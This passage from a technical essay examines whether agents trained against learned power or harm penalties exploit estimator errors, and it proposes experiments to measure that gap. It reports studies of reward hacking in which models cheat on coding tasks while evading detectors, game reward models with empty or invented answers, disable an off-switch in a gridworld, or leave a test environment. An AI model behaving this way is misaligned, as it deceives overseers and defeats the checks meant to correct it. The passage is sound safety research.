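The last two columns are the fairest comparison of learned and true labels, because neither kind of agent was pursuing points. The classifier reduced physical power only a quarter as much as true labels did. None of these agents had trained against the classifier, so they couldn't have learned to exploit it. The gap must come from ordinary classifier errors, selecting the lowest scores, and perhaps differences in how the two agents turned scores into choices.

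The classifier for physical power caught 85% of the actions with that label, but its other reported figures imply that about nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. When a classifier flags that many harmless actions, avoiding its flags does little to steer an agent away from the few actions that matter. The averages are also unstable. For the agent trained for points, the standard deviation of physical power across games was larger than the mean.

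Better classifiers may not close the gap. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a commercial classifier called Jev, concludes that the annotations and the model's sensitivity to the order of the options both limit how well a model can detect the labels in the MACHIAVELLI games. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tests penalties with a calibrated weight on the same games.

### When misclassification becomes exploitation

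*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true value of a language model's response as its learned reward plus an error, and the same notation works for a harm classifier. If the classifier is frozen, its error on any particular response stays fixed, but training the model against it can change the average error by changing which responses the model produces. Exploitation is the growth in error caused by this training, as distinct from the ordinary misclassification that existed beforehand.

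A classifier's miss rate can rise during training even as the number of harmful responses it misses falls, so it matters which one is measured. Suppose that before training, 100 of every 1,000 responses are harmful and the classifier misses ten of them. Training then eliminates 88 of the 90 harmful responses it catches and four of the ten it misses. The classifier now misses six of the remaining eight, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 75%, but the number it misses has fallen from ten to six. The penalty has worked, though the classifier is now a poor guide to the remaining harm. If the number of missed responses had instead risen from ten to 40, the penalty would have been pushing the policy toward harmful responses the classifier misses, or at least failing to prevent that shift.

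*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) calls the first outcome concentration and the second escape. Even escape isn't conclusive evidence of exploitation, because the task reward may be making every kind of harm more common. A control run can settle this if its classifier starts with the same accuracy but makes its errors at random.

### Cost models in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings and on labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. They used the labels to make the model score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

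A language model was then trained to maximize the helpfulness reward minus λ times this cost. The algorithm adjusted λ using the estimated cost, as is also done with some cost critics, so an underestimate would also have lowered λ.

Dai and colleagues went through this process three times, each time collecting new responses from the current model, having people label them and training a new cost model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is strong evidence that a learned harm penalty can work even when the task reward favors detailed answers to harmful requests, but it doesn't show that the first cost model would have kept working without new data.

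The cost models classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Each figure describes a new cost model tested on new data, and the later data included harder prompts, so the drop does not by itself show that the error grows under optimization. A direct test would apply the first cost model to responses from the third round and compare its classifications with the human labels.

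Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found the opposite error, with the cost model classifying many safe responses as unsafe. Of 1,000 responses from a model trained by Dai and colleagues' method, the cost model classified only 94 as safe, but human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. For example, the cost model flagged a response advising someone to call a locksmith or wait.

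The paper gives two reasons for the cost model's errors. First, the model reacts more to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" than to what a response means. Second, when annotators rank two safe responses, training raises the cost of the one ranked more harmful, even though both are harmless. Five responses to a prompt give ten such comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels.

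Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their result is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of around 85% that Dai and colleagues measured. Differences in the prompts or in how they ran the cost model may explain part of the discrepancy. The result is also the opposite of what exploitation would produce, because a policy that had learned to exploit this cost model would write responses that the model classified as safe.

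Overestimates can still make a power penalty less safe. If the penalty flags so many harmless actions that the agent gets nothing done, the designer may lower the penalty's weight, λ, which also weakens the penalty on dangerous actions. A classifier that depends on particular words can also miss harm that a response describes in other words.

### Measuring missed harm during training

Lee and colleagues trained two language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, against a harm classifier called Jev for 300 steps each. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 − p, where p was Jev's estimate of the probability that the response was harmful. On other prompts, the models lost reward for refusing to answer. During training, two other AI models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also checked the responses for harm, but their verdicts did not affect the reward.

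Before training, the confident errors that a policy could exploit in Jev were all underestimates of harm. Of 267 responses that people had labeled harmful, Jev passed 30 with at least 93% confidence, and it never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence.

Optimization mostly didn't exploit Jev's errors. As measured by Qwen3Guard, the amount of harm that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly so in seven. Missed harm usually fell more slowly than caught harm, so the remaining harm became more concentrated in what Jev missed, as in the example where the miss rate rose to 75%. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness on the other prompts, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

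Escape did occur when they changed the form of the reward. In two runs with the Llama model, a response earned the full reward if p was below 0.5 and nothing otherwise, and missed harm rose significantly in both. Under this rule, a response with a p of 0.49 earns as much as one with a p of 0.01, so the policy gains nothing by becoming safer than the threshold requires. In Jiminy Cricket, by contrast, a threshold worked better than subtracting the raw score, which left harm at 2.42 and reduced the agent's points. The results may differ because of the quality of the scores. Jev's probabilities are well calibrated, so a threshold discards useful information, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' raw scores mostly added noise.

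The models used to check for harm in these measurements also make mistakes. When people reviewed a sample of responses from late in training that Jev had passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3% of them harmful, so much of the harm that Jev appeared to miss may have been false alarms. The checking models probably also missed some harmful responses, because harm classifiers tend to miss the same ones. Llama Guard missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed before training, but would have missed only about three if the two models' errors were independent.

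### How the task affects exploitation

Lee and colleagues' models had little reason to exploit Jev. On harmful prompts, they were rewarded only for a low estimate of harm, which they could get by refusing. A power-penalized agent can have more reason to exploit its classifier, because avoiding actions that bring power may mean losing task reward.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this kind of conflict in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. A language model could earn reward on coding problems by solving them or by cheating, and it was penalized when a detector flagged cheating. They found that training against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection, and in most runs with ordinary detectors the model ended up cheating.

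The study also included a control to separate exploitation from misclassification. It simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These worked at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher, probably because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Although the 90% detector missed one case in ten, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

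In the optimizer's curse, purely random errors are enough to mislead a planner, because it has one fixed estimate for each option and can pick the option with the most favourable error. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the errors were unrelated to the content of the response, so they averaged out over many training steps for any type of behaviour. A frozen power estimator makes the same error every time the agent takes the same action in the same state, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

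The clearest failure comes from a learned reward rather than a penalty. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. Its only reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. With a Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

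To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it did not reflect correct answers either.

The Qwen model is closer to a penalty, because it checks for wrong steps and gives a solution the score of its worst step. The language model learned to stop after one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step and contained no mistakes. An agent that minimized a power penalty and had no task reward could likewise score well by doing nothing.

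The competition problems were probably too hard for the small model, so it had few ways to raise its score by reasoning better. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, by contrast, quality improved before it declined. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training data reduced cheating, which also suggests that difficulty matters. If the same holds for power penalties, an agent is most likely to exploit the estimate on tasks that it can't do well without gaining power.

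## Measuring the gap between learned and exact penalties

Researchers can test directly whether an agent exploits a learned power penalty by using an environment small enough to compute the exact one. They can compare the estimated penalty P̂ with the exact penalty P for every action in every state, and see whether the agent favors actions for which P̂ is too low. Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* uses gridworlds small enough for this comparison, but it reports how the agents behaved, not how accurate the penalties were.

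### Computing the exact penalty

The researcher lists every state and, for each action, the probability of each next state. Value iteration then applies Bellman's equation repeatedly to a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward. If a full sweep changes no entry by more than θ, every entry is within θγ/(1 − γ) of its true value. At a discount factor γ of 0.996, that bound is 249θ, so a θ of one millionth limits the error to 0.00025. The researcher then computes P from the finished tables using the formulas for PENALTY and SCALE, and P̂ from the learned Q-values using the same formulas.

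The learned and exact penalties have to be computed for the same problem. In *Conservative Agency*, an episode ends after 20 steps, but the agent doesn't observe the step count. The researcher can include the count in the state or ignore the limit. An auxiliary reward of 1 per step is worth 250 without the limit but only 19 at the start of a 20-step episode, so if only one calculation includes the limit, the difference could look like a large estimation error.

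### Four measures of error

Suppose a gridworld has 40 states with five actions each, one of which is the no-op. In most states, the exact penalties are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In the other two, the last action is a shortcut with a penalty of 3.0. Estimator A gives the shortcuts a penalty of only 0.2 and every no-op the correct penalty of zero. Half of its other estimates are 0.02 too high and half are 0.02 too low. Estimator B adds 0.3 to every penalty except the no-op's.

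The reference policy acts at random and takes a shortcut once in 1,000 steps. A shortcut earns a task reward of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5, so it scores 0.9 under estimator A and −0.65 under estimator B. Suppose that the policy trained against A takes one shortcut in each ten-step episode, the policy trained against B takes none, and neither uses the no-op. If A's small errors cancel along both paths, the results are:

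| Measure | Definition | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Mean size of the difference between P and P̂ over all states and actions | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| Worst-case error | Largest difference for any state and action | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Ranking error | Share of pairs of actions in the same state that P̂ puts in the wrong order | 1% | 0% |
| Exploitation gap | Mean of P − P̂ on the penalized policy's path, minus its mean on the reference policy's path | 0.28 | −0.06 |

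Estimator A has less than a fifth of B's average error and ranks 99% of pairs correctly, yet only A leads the agent to take the shortcut. The problem shows up in the worst-case error, but that error would be just as large if the shortcuts earned no reward and the agent never took them. The exploitation gap avoids this because it counts only errors on actions the policies take.

Because the gap is an average per step, harmless steps dilute it. If the agent took the same shortcut and then waited for 90 steps, the gap would fall from 0.28 to 0.025, though the agent would have gained just as much power. A study should therefore also report the total underestimation per episode, which is 2.8 in both cases.

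The average error also depends on how much weight each state and action gets. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compared learned Q-functions with exact ones in eight small environments. They tried weighting all actions equally and weighting them by how often a random policy, the current policy or the best policy took them. Training on broad mixtures of states and actions generally gave better policies.

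Fu and colleagues' method can also locate the source of an error. They trained networks on every state and action, using the true transition probabilities, so there was no sampling noise. They then compared the result with the same network's best fit to the exact Q-function. Small networks often ended up much further from the exact values than this best fit, which means much of their error came from learning from their own estimates. The study used ordinary task rewards, but the same comparison would work for auxiliary Q-functions.

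### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with a side effect to avoid. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. In Correction, it can disable its off-switch, and the episode ends after two steps unless it does. In Offset, it is rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put the vase back. In Interference, it should not block a pallet moving toward a person. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and completing the task earns a reward of 1.

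In each trial, the agent learned a table of Q-values for each of 30 random auxiliary reward functions. It acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then for 2,000 more it mostly chose the action with the highest estimated value under the penalized reward. The default λ was 0.67.

Two agents learned their behaviour by Q-learning, one with the AUP penalty and one with no penalty. The others were the nine-step planners with perfect models, and those with an AUP penalty used the learning agent's auxiliary Q-values. Three AUP planners had altered penalties. One compared the present with the starting state, another compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, and the third counted only decreases in attainable utility. The last planner used relative reachability, an earlier penalty for making states harder to reach.

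| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP planner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP planner, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP planner, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP planner, compared with starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP by Q-learning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
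| Relative reachability planner | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Q-learning, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A pass means the best available outcome. In Correction, that means leaving the off-switch alone and not completing the task.

The standard AUP planner passed every test with learned Q-values, so its estimates were accurate enough for these choices, though not necessarily close to exact. If a safe route takes two extra steps, the delay reduces the agent's reward by only 0.8%, before counting any penalties for the extra moves. A penalty for the unsafe route could therefore be far too low and still deter the agent.

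The penalized agents' failures provide little evidence about estimation error. Turner and colleagues trace every failure to the way the penalty is defined, so an agent with exact Q-values should also fail. For instance, the Q-learning agent disables the off-switch because it uses AUP's one-step comparison, whereas the standard planner makes the comparison after nine steps.

Most estimation errors also don't affect the penalty for reaching the goal. The episode ends there, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, and their ratio is 1 regardless of the estimates for doing nothing. The agent therefore earns 1 − λ for reaching the goal, and it never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

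Varying γ gave the clearest sign of estimation error. In Options, the Q-learning agent did best at a γ of about 0.996. Lower values made the penalty too sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings. Performance also fell as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the agent needing more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

In one bad result from an early version of the experiments, an agent stopped a person from eating a plate of sushi. Turner was fairly sure this happened because the agent learned its Q-values and its behaviour at the same time (online learning), since planners that used the learned auxiliary Q-values consistently behaved well. This suggests that the auxiliary values were good enough but the agent learned the wrong thing from them. The evidence is weak, because a planner that looks several steps ahead may also be less sensitive to errors than a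 Q-learning agent.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The convergence proof by Turner and colleagues covers both the penalty and the Q-function for the penalized reward. It assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent explores without limit, that its choices become greedy in the limit, and that SCALE converges and stays positive. The learning rate α must also shrink slowly enough that the sum of its values is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

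The proof first shows that Q-learning brings the auxiliary Q-values close to their exact values. PENALTY, SCALE and the penalized reward then get close to theirs as well. Because errors in the penalized reward add up over time, the proof requires this reward to be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its exact value everywhere to bring the final Q-function within ε of its own. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.996, this means the reward must be accurate to within 0.0002.

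The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Suppose an agent can stay in a room that gives an auxiliary reward of 1 per step, so that staying forever has a value of 250 when γ is 0.996. The agent's estimate of this value starts at zero and is updated each time it stays. A learning rate of 1/t, where t counts the updates, meets the theorem's conditions. After a million updates, the estimate is only 14, and reaching 125 takes about 10⁷⁵ updates. If doing nothing outside the room has zero auxiliary value, the unscaled penalty for entering is too low by almost as much as the room's estimate is.

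The experiments used a constant learning rate of 1, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because its squares have an infinite sum. When actions have predictable results, this rate works much better than 1/t because each update is the same as a value iteration update to one entry. After 500 updates, the estimate for the room reaches 216, compared with an exact value of 250. The same number of updates gives a less accurate estimate as γ approaches 1. The estimate is within 1% of the exact value when γ is 0.99, but 61% too low when γ is 0.999. If results are random, the estimate never settles with a learning rate of 1, because each update replaces it with one based on the latest outcome.

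Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, work out how much data Q-learning needs with better learning rates. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to bring every Q-value within ε of its exact value grows in proportion to

(number of states) · (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.996 to 0.999 multiplies this by 256. A small environment can still be hard, since their proof that Q-learning can need this many samples uses one with four states and two actions. The formula also assumes that the learner gets a new sample of every action in every state each round. An agent exploring on its own may hardly ever try the actions that bring the most power.

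Predictable gridworlds are much easier than this worst case, so the formula doesn't show that Turner and colleagues trained too briefly. But both calculations show that a proof of convergence gives little information about the size of P − P̂ after 6,000 episodes.

### Side effects under exact and learned rewards

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, come closest to testing an exact version of such a penalty against a learned one. Besides its task reward, their agent receives an auxiliary reward for remaining able to reach randomly chosen goal states later. Their preferred version ignores goals that would have become unreachable even if the agent had done nothing. Like AUP, this reward depends on what the agent could achieve, but it doesn't penalize gains in power.

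One group of agents used exact values for the auxiliary reward, and another used a small neural network that learned to estimate them during training. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode. Side effects include breaking a vase or pushing a box somewhere the agent can't recover it from.

| Environment | No auxiliary reward | Exact | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
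| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The learned reward prevented most side effects, but less reliably than the exact reward wherever the researchers could run both. Estimation error is a natural explanation, but the two groups of agents also differed in other ways. The agents trained with the exact reward used a γ of 0.99, while those trained with the learned reward used 0.95. With two boxes, the exact-reward agents also trained for ten times as many episodes. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight of the auxiliary reward separately for each group. They don't report errors for individual states, so readers can't tell whether the agents sought out states where the network was wrong.

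An inaccurate estimate can improve behaviour if the exact quantity is flawed. Without the adjustment for doing nothing, the exact reward led the agent to take a person's sushi in every episode to keep more goals reachable. With the learned reward, it did so in only 64% of episodes.

### Exact and learned empowerment

Researchers have compared estimates more directly for empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence future states. Empowerment is harder to compute exactly than attainable utility. Value iteration reuses the values of neighboring states to compute attainable utility. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that empowerment instead requires a separate optimization for each state, over all action sequences of a chosen length. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences, and each additional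 step multiplies that number by five.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared exact and learned empowerment over five steps in gridworlds with at most 400 states. The networks received only images of the gridworld. In an environment with two rooms, the learned values had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact ones and an R² of 0.90. This could mean that the learned values rose and fell with the exact ones but differed from them by a consistent amount. Learned and exact empowerment were also highest in the same places.

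Mohamed and Rezende trained agents to seek empowerment, using a network that predicts which actions led from one state to another. The method uses these predictions to calculate a lower bound on empowerment, and the worse they are, the further the bound falls below the true value. This gives an agent penalized for empowerment, unlike one seeking it, a reason to prefer states where the predictions are poor, because its estimated empowerment is lower there. Mohamed and Rezende did not test whether penalized agents do this.

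*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* makes a similar comparison for text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It measures effective empowerment, which is how much the agent's actual choices influence later states, rather than the most influence it could have. The paper calculates its reference values by counting how often each action led to each later state in 800 records of play, so these values are also estimates.

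Across states, the learned values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted ones. If both were roughly normally distributed, the learned values would put between 11% and 20% of pairs of states in the wrong order. Their typical error was 0.06 bits in the gridworld and 0.16 bits in the puzzle, where one agent's average empowerment was only 0.29 bits. When the same state could be described in different words, counting failed, with typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits, while the learned estimates stayed about as accurate as before.

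The paper also tested whether the estimate detects a gain in power. A language model agent had to find login details on a hidden page of a shopping website and use them to reach the administration panel. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so a penalty based on the raw estimate would have rewarded some failed attempts.

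Some agents that achieved little had high estimated empowerment. In one set of tasks, small models made up many kinds of invalid tool calls, and the varied error messages raised their estimates. In another, a model often left the test environment for real websites. The paper treats this model's high score as a misleading measure of ability because the model was failing its task, but a power penalty arguably should count access to the open internet. None of these agents was trained to lower its estimated empowerment, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates would be under that training.

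### An experiment to measure the exploitation gap

No published study appears to report the exploitation gap for a power penalty. Turner and colleagues' experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife show how penalized agents behave. The empowerment studies compare estimates with reference values, but their agents don't minimize the estimates. Comparisons of cost critics' estimates with measured costs come closer to measuring this gap, but they don't involve power.

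The experiment would need little computing power:

1. Build a gridworld with a few thousand states, and include a gain in power that random exploration rarely finds. For example, a locked room could open only after eight particular moves at the start of an episode. With five actions, 4,000 random episodes have about a 1% chance of including that sequence.
2. Compute P for every state and action by value iteration.
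3. Train auxiliary Q-functions on the reference policy's data and freeze them. Use tables in some runs and neural networks in others, and repeat each run with new data.
4. Train one policy on R − λP̂, one on R − λP and one on the task reward R alone.
5. Record P − P̂ at every step of each policy's path and of the reference policy's path, and calculate all four measures.

The policy trained with the exact penalty P is again the control. It is needed here because the task may lead any competent agent into unfamiliar states where P̂ is too low, which would produce a positive exploitation gap even if the agent gained nothing from the error. If the policy trained on P̂ has a much larger gap than the control, the difference comes from optimizing against the estimate. If the two gaps are equally large, the estimator is inaccurate in the states that the task requires.

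The same set-up could test ways of making the estimate more accurate. After the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues suggested that an agent could directly learn the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, instead of learning a full auxiliary Q-function and subtracting. Researchers could train both kinds of estimator on the same data and compare their exploitation gaps as well as their average errors.

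## Refitting the estimator on states the policy reaches

A frozen estimator keeps its errors however often a policy exploits them. The natural remedy is to retrain it on what the policy does. For an AUP penalty, this makes a loop:

1. Train a policy on the penalized reward, R − λP̂.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, the actions it takes and what happens next.
3. Add these records to the old data and retrain the auxiliary Q-functions.
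4. Compute P̂ from the new Q-functions and start again.

Repeatedly refitting the estimator is meant to reduce extrapolation error by adding data from the states the penalized policy reaches. Most of the evidence about this method comes from imitation learning and reward models, so it applies to power penalties only by analogy.

### DAgger

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. If it trains only on the expert's driving, it never learns what to do after drifting off the road. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that a policy with error rate ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε errors over T steps. This is because one error leads to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learned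 policy drive and asks the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. The next policy trains on all the expert's answers so far.

DAgger's extra cost over T steps is provably at most uTε, plus a term that shrinks as the rounds continue. Here ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the collected states, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, T²ε is 10, while uTε is 0.1.

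A power penalty fits this guarantee badly. The expert has to give the right answer in every state, but for AUP the right answer is the exact Q-value, which nobody has. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If an agent gains power and keeps it, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. The guarantee also covers only the best policy in the sequence, or one picked at random, and not necessarily the last. Picking the policy with the lowest P̂ would select for underestimates again, and a policy picked at random could be an early one that exploited them.

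Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the loop to planners that learn a model of their environment. They note that a model can badly underestimate costs in states where it has little data, which leads the policy to those states. In each round, they collect half of the new data with the current policy and half from a separate source of exploration. On a simulated helicopter, this worked better than training on a single batch, whichever source of exploration they used. An older method that used an expert's flights only in the first round improved and then leveled off, which they attribute to a lack of exploration.

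A designer could learn a model of an environment's dynamics this way and use it to compute the auxiliary Q-functions. But Ross and Bagnell's theorem wouldn't cover the result, because the theorem assumes a known cost function, and an AUP penalty would change whenever the model did.

### Learning that an action is dangerous by taking it

In the "grab" example, the estimator's training data doesn't include the action that leads to the rewarding room, so P̂ is 0 when it should be 9. The policy grabs, and the new data contains one grab and one step in the room. The grab alone would not change the estimate, because the auxiliary reward arrives only in the room, but Q-learning can replay both records. After three updates, the room's estimated value is 2.71 and the penalty for grab is 2.44, which lowers grab's score from 1 to −0.22. Further replays bring P̂ close to 9.

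By then the agent can't leave the room. The correction can deter later agents, or the same agent after a reset, but it can't undo the grab. Even if the agent could leave, the corrected penalty would discourage it, because leaving permanently would cut its attainable utility by 9 and AUP penalizes losses as heavily as gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training, since the method only shapes the agent's final policy.

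Simulation is one way round this. Some simulators let a designer set up any state directly and try the grab action without first training a policy that finds it. Others only run forward or restart from the beginning. Both kinds have to include the source of power. If the programmers didn't know that a password also opens the payroll system, the simulated password won't open it, and more simulated data won't raise the penalty.

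Another way is to let the agent act for real where operators can reverse the results, for instance by restoring a saved copy of a computer system. The estimates should then leave out the effect of the reversal. Suppose operators remove the agent after five steps in the room. If the training data treats this as the end of all reward, the room appears to be worth 4.1 instead of 10, and the penalty for grab is 3.7 instead of 9. The designer should instead treat the removal as the point where the recording stops, and use the estimator to predict what staying would have been worth. This approach helps little with actions like sending an email or persuading someone, which restoring a saved copy can't undo.

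### Known rewards, unknown uses

AUP has an advantage here because the designer chose the auxiliary rewards, which means a program can calculate them for any recorded state. Each new transition is a correct training example for all the auxiliary Q-functions, and nobody has to judge whether it was dangerous.

Refitting a harm classifier requires new labels. Dai and colleagues had people label responses in each of their three rounds. If another AI model provides the labels, it may share the classifier's errors. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against two small reward models, neither of which could distinguish correct factual answers from incorrect ones. Against one, the language models learned to invent details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies on at least 97% of test questions. Against the other, they learned to avoid answering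 factual questions. Relabeling these responses with either reward model would have added data with the same errors.

Wang and colleagues also checked a random share of responses against better reward models and penalized the language model when its score was inflated. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. They didn't use the checks to retrain the reward models, but a designer with few reliable labels faces a similar trade-off.

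Correct rewards still don't guarantee the right data. Suppose the agent has to press a button in the room to collect the auxiliary reward. The penalized policy grabbed to earn task reward and has no reason to press the button. Its data includes the room but never the reward, so P̂ for grab stays at 0 no matter how many rounds the designer runs. Similarly, an agent might copy every password in a company and use only one. An AUP penalty depends on what the agent could do with its new position if it pursued the auxiliary reward, and the penalized policy doesn't pursue it.

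The loop therefore needs an extra step, in which other agents start from the states the penalized policy reached and pursue the auxiliary rewards. Ross and Bagnell's bound depends on how well the exploration data covers what a good policy does. It multiplies the model's error by the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in some state to how often the data includes that state and action. If the best policy for the auxiliary reward spends half its time pressing the button, and presses make up 0.1% of the exploration data, this factor is at least 500. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the data has to cover the best policy for each one.

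### Updating alongside the policy

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used the fastest form of the loop, updating the auxiliary Q-functions and the agent's own values after every step. The estimator can then learn from an exploit during the same training run, which the frozen SafeLife network could not do. But the policy's objective also changes during training. As P̂ for grab rises from 0 to 9, the action's score falls from 1 to −3.5, and what the agent has learned about the route to it goes out of date. When an early agent stopped a person from eating sushi, Turner suspected that this kind of joint learning was the cause. A designer who reuses stored experience also has to recalculate the penalties in it.

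For AUP in a small environment, the target eventually stops changing, because the penalized policy affects only which auxiliary Q-values get data, not their exact values.

A reward model that learns by comparison with the policy's latest output has no fixed target to converge to. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, studied this with a video generator. When they trained the generator against a frozen reward model, the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28% over 1,000 steps while the reward kept rising. They then kept refitting the reward model on the generator's current videos. That share at first rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, but later fell to between 17% and 19% as the generator learned to make nearly still videos.

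Anchoring the generator to real videos prevented the collapse at least up to step 600, when 87% of its videos had motion. The anchors kept its output similar to real videos and stopped rewarding a generated video once it scored as well as a matching real one. Refitting alone was not enough in this case. The refits used no new judgments of the generated videos. They trained the reward model to rank good real videos above generated ones and poor real ones, but not to rank generated videos against each other. That is much weaker information than AUP gets from a known auxiliary reward.

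A slower alternative is to freeze the estimator while the policy trains and refit it between rounds. This gives the policy a stable target, but also a whole round in which to exploit each error.

### Repeated training of reward models

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the slower version. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a new reward model on the comparisons and trained a policy against the new reward model.

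The gap between the learned score and the judge's score shrank from round to round. In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the original model, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

Keeping the data from every round worked best, partly because there was four times as much data by the last round. But training on only the latest data, with no increase in quantity, also gave a large improvement over the first round, so data from the newer policies evidently helped.

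Where each policy started mattered even more. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, despite having a new reward model. An agent that has learned to exploit a power estimate may likewise need retraining from scratch once the designer corrects the estimate.

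Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in a more recent study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to act as a counselor and listed 20 habits that it had picked up because the reward model scored them highly, such as starting replies with "Okay." They built about 15,000 comparisons in which a good reply without these habits was preferred to one with them, added these to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. When they trained a new policy against it, the policy's score on an outside benchmark again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing, and its bad habits were mostly new ones. They refitted the reward model only once, so the result doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues, who still found overoptimization after four rounds.

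Baldo and colleagues had more success leaving the reward model unchanged and adding penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of replies and could write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to reward. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 over the last quarter of training, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. But the method can penalize a habit only after it appears. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as fast as before until a penalty covered it. This delay is tolerable for a verbal habit, but a penalty for seizing power would come only after the seizure, which is the grab problem again.

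### Cycles and convergence

Refitting can cycle between the same errors if the estimator trains only on data from the latest round. Suppose an agent can gain power by taking over servers or accounts. The agent takes over servers, so the designer refits the estimator on servers. The estimator then underestimates the power that accounts give, so the agent takes those over, and the next refit makes the estimator underestimate servers again. Keeping the data from every round prevents this as long as the estimator can fit all of it.

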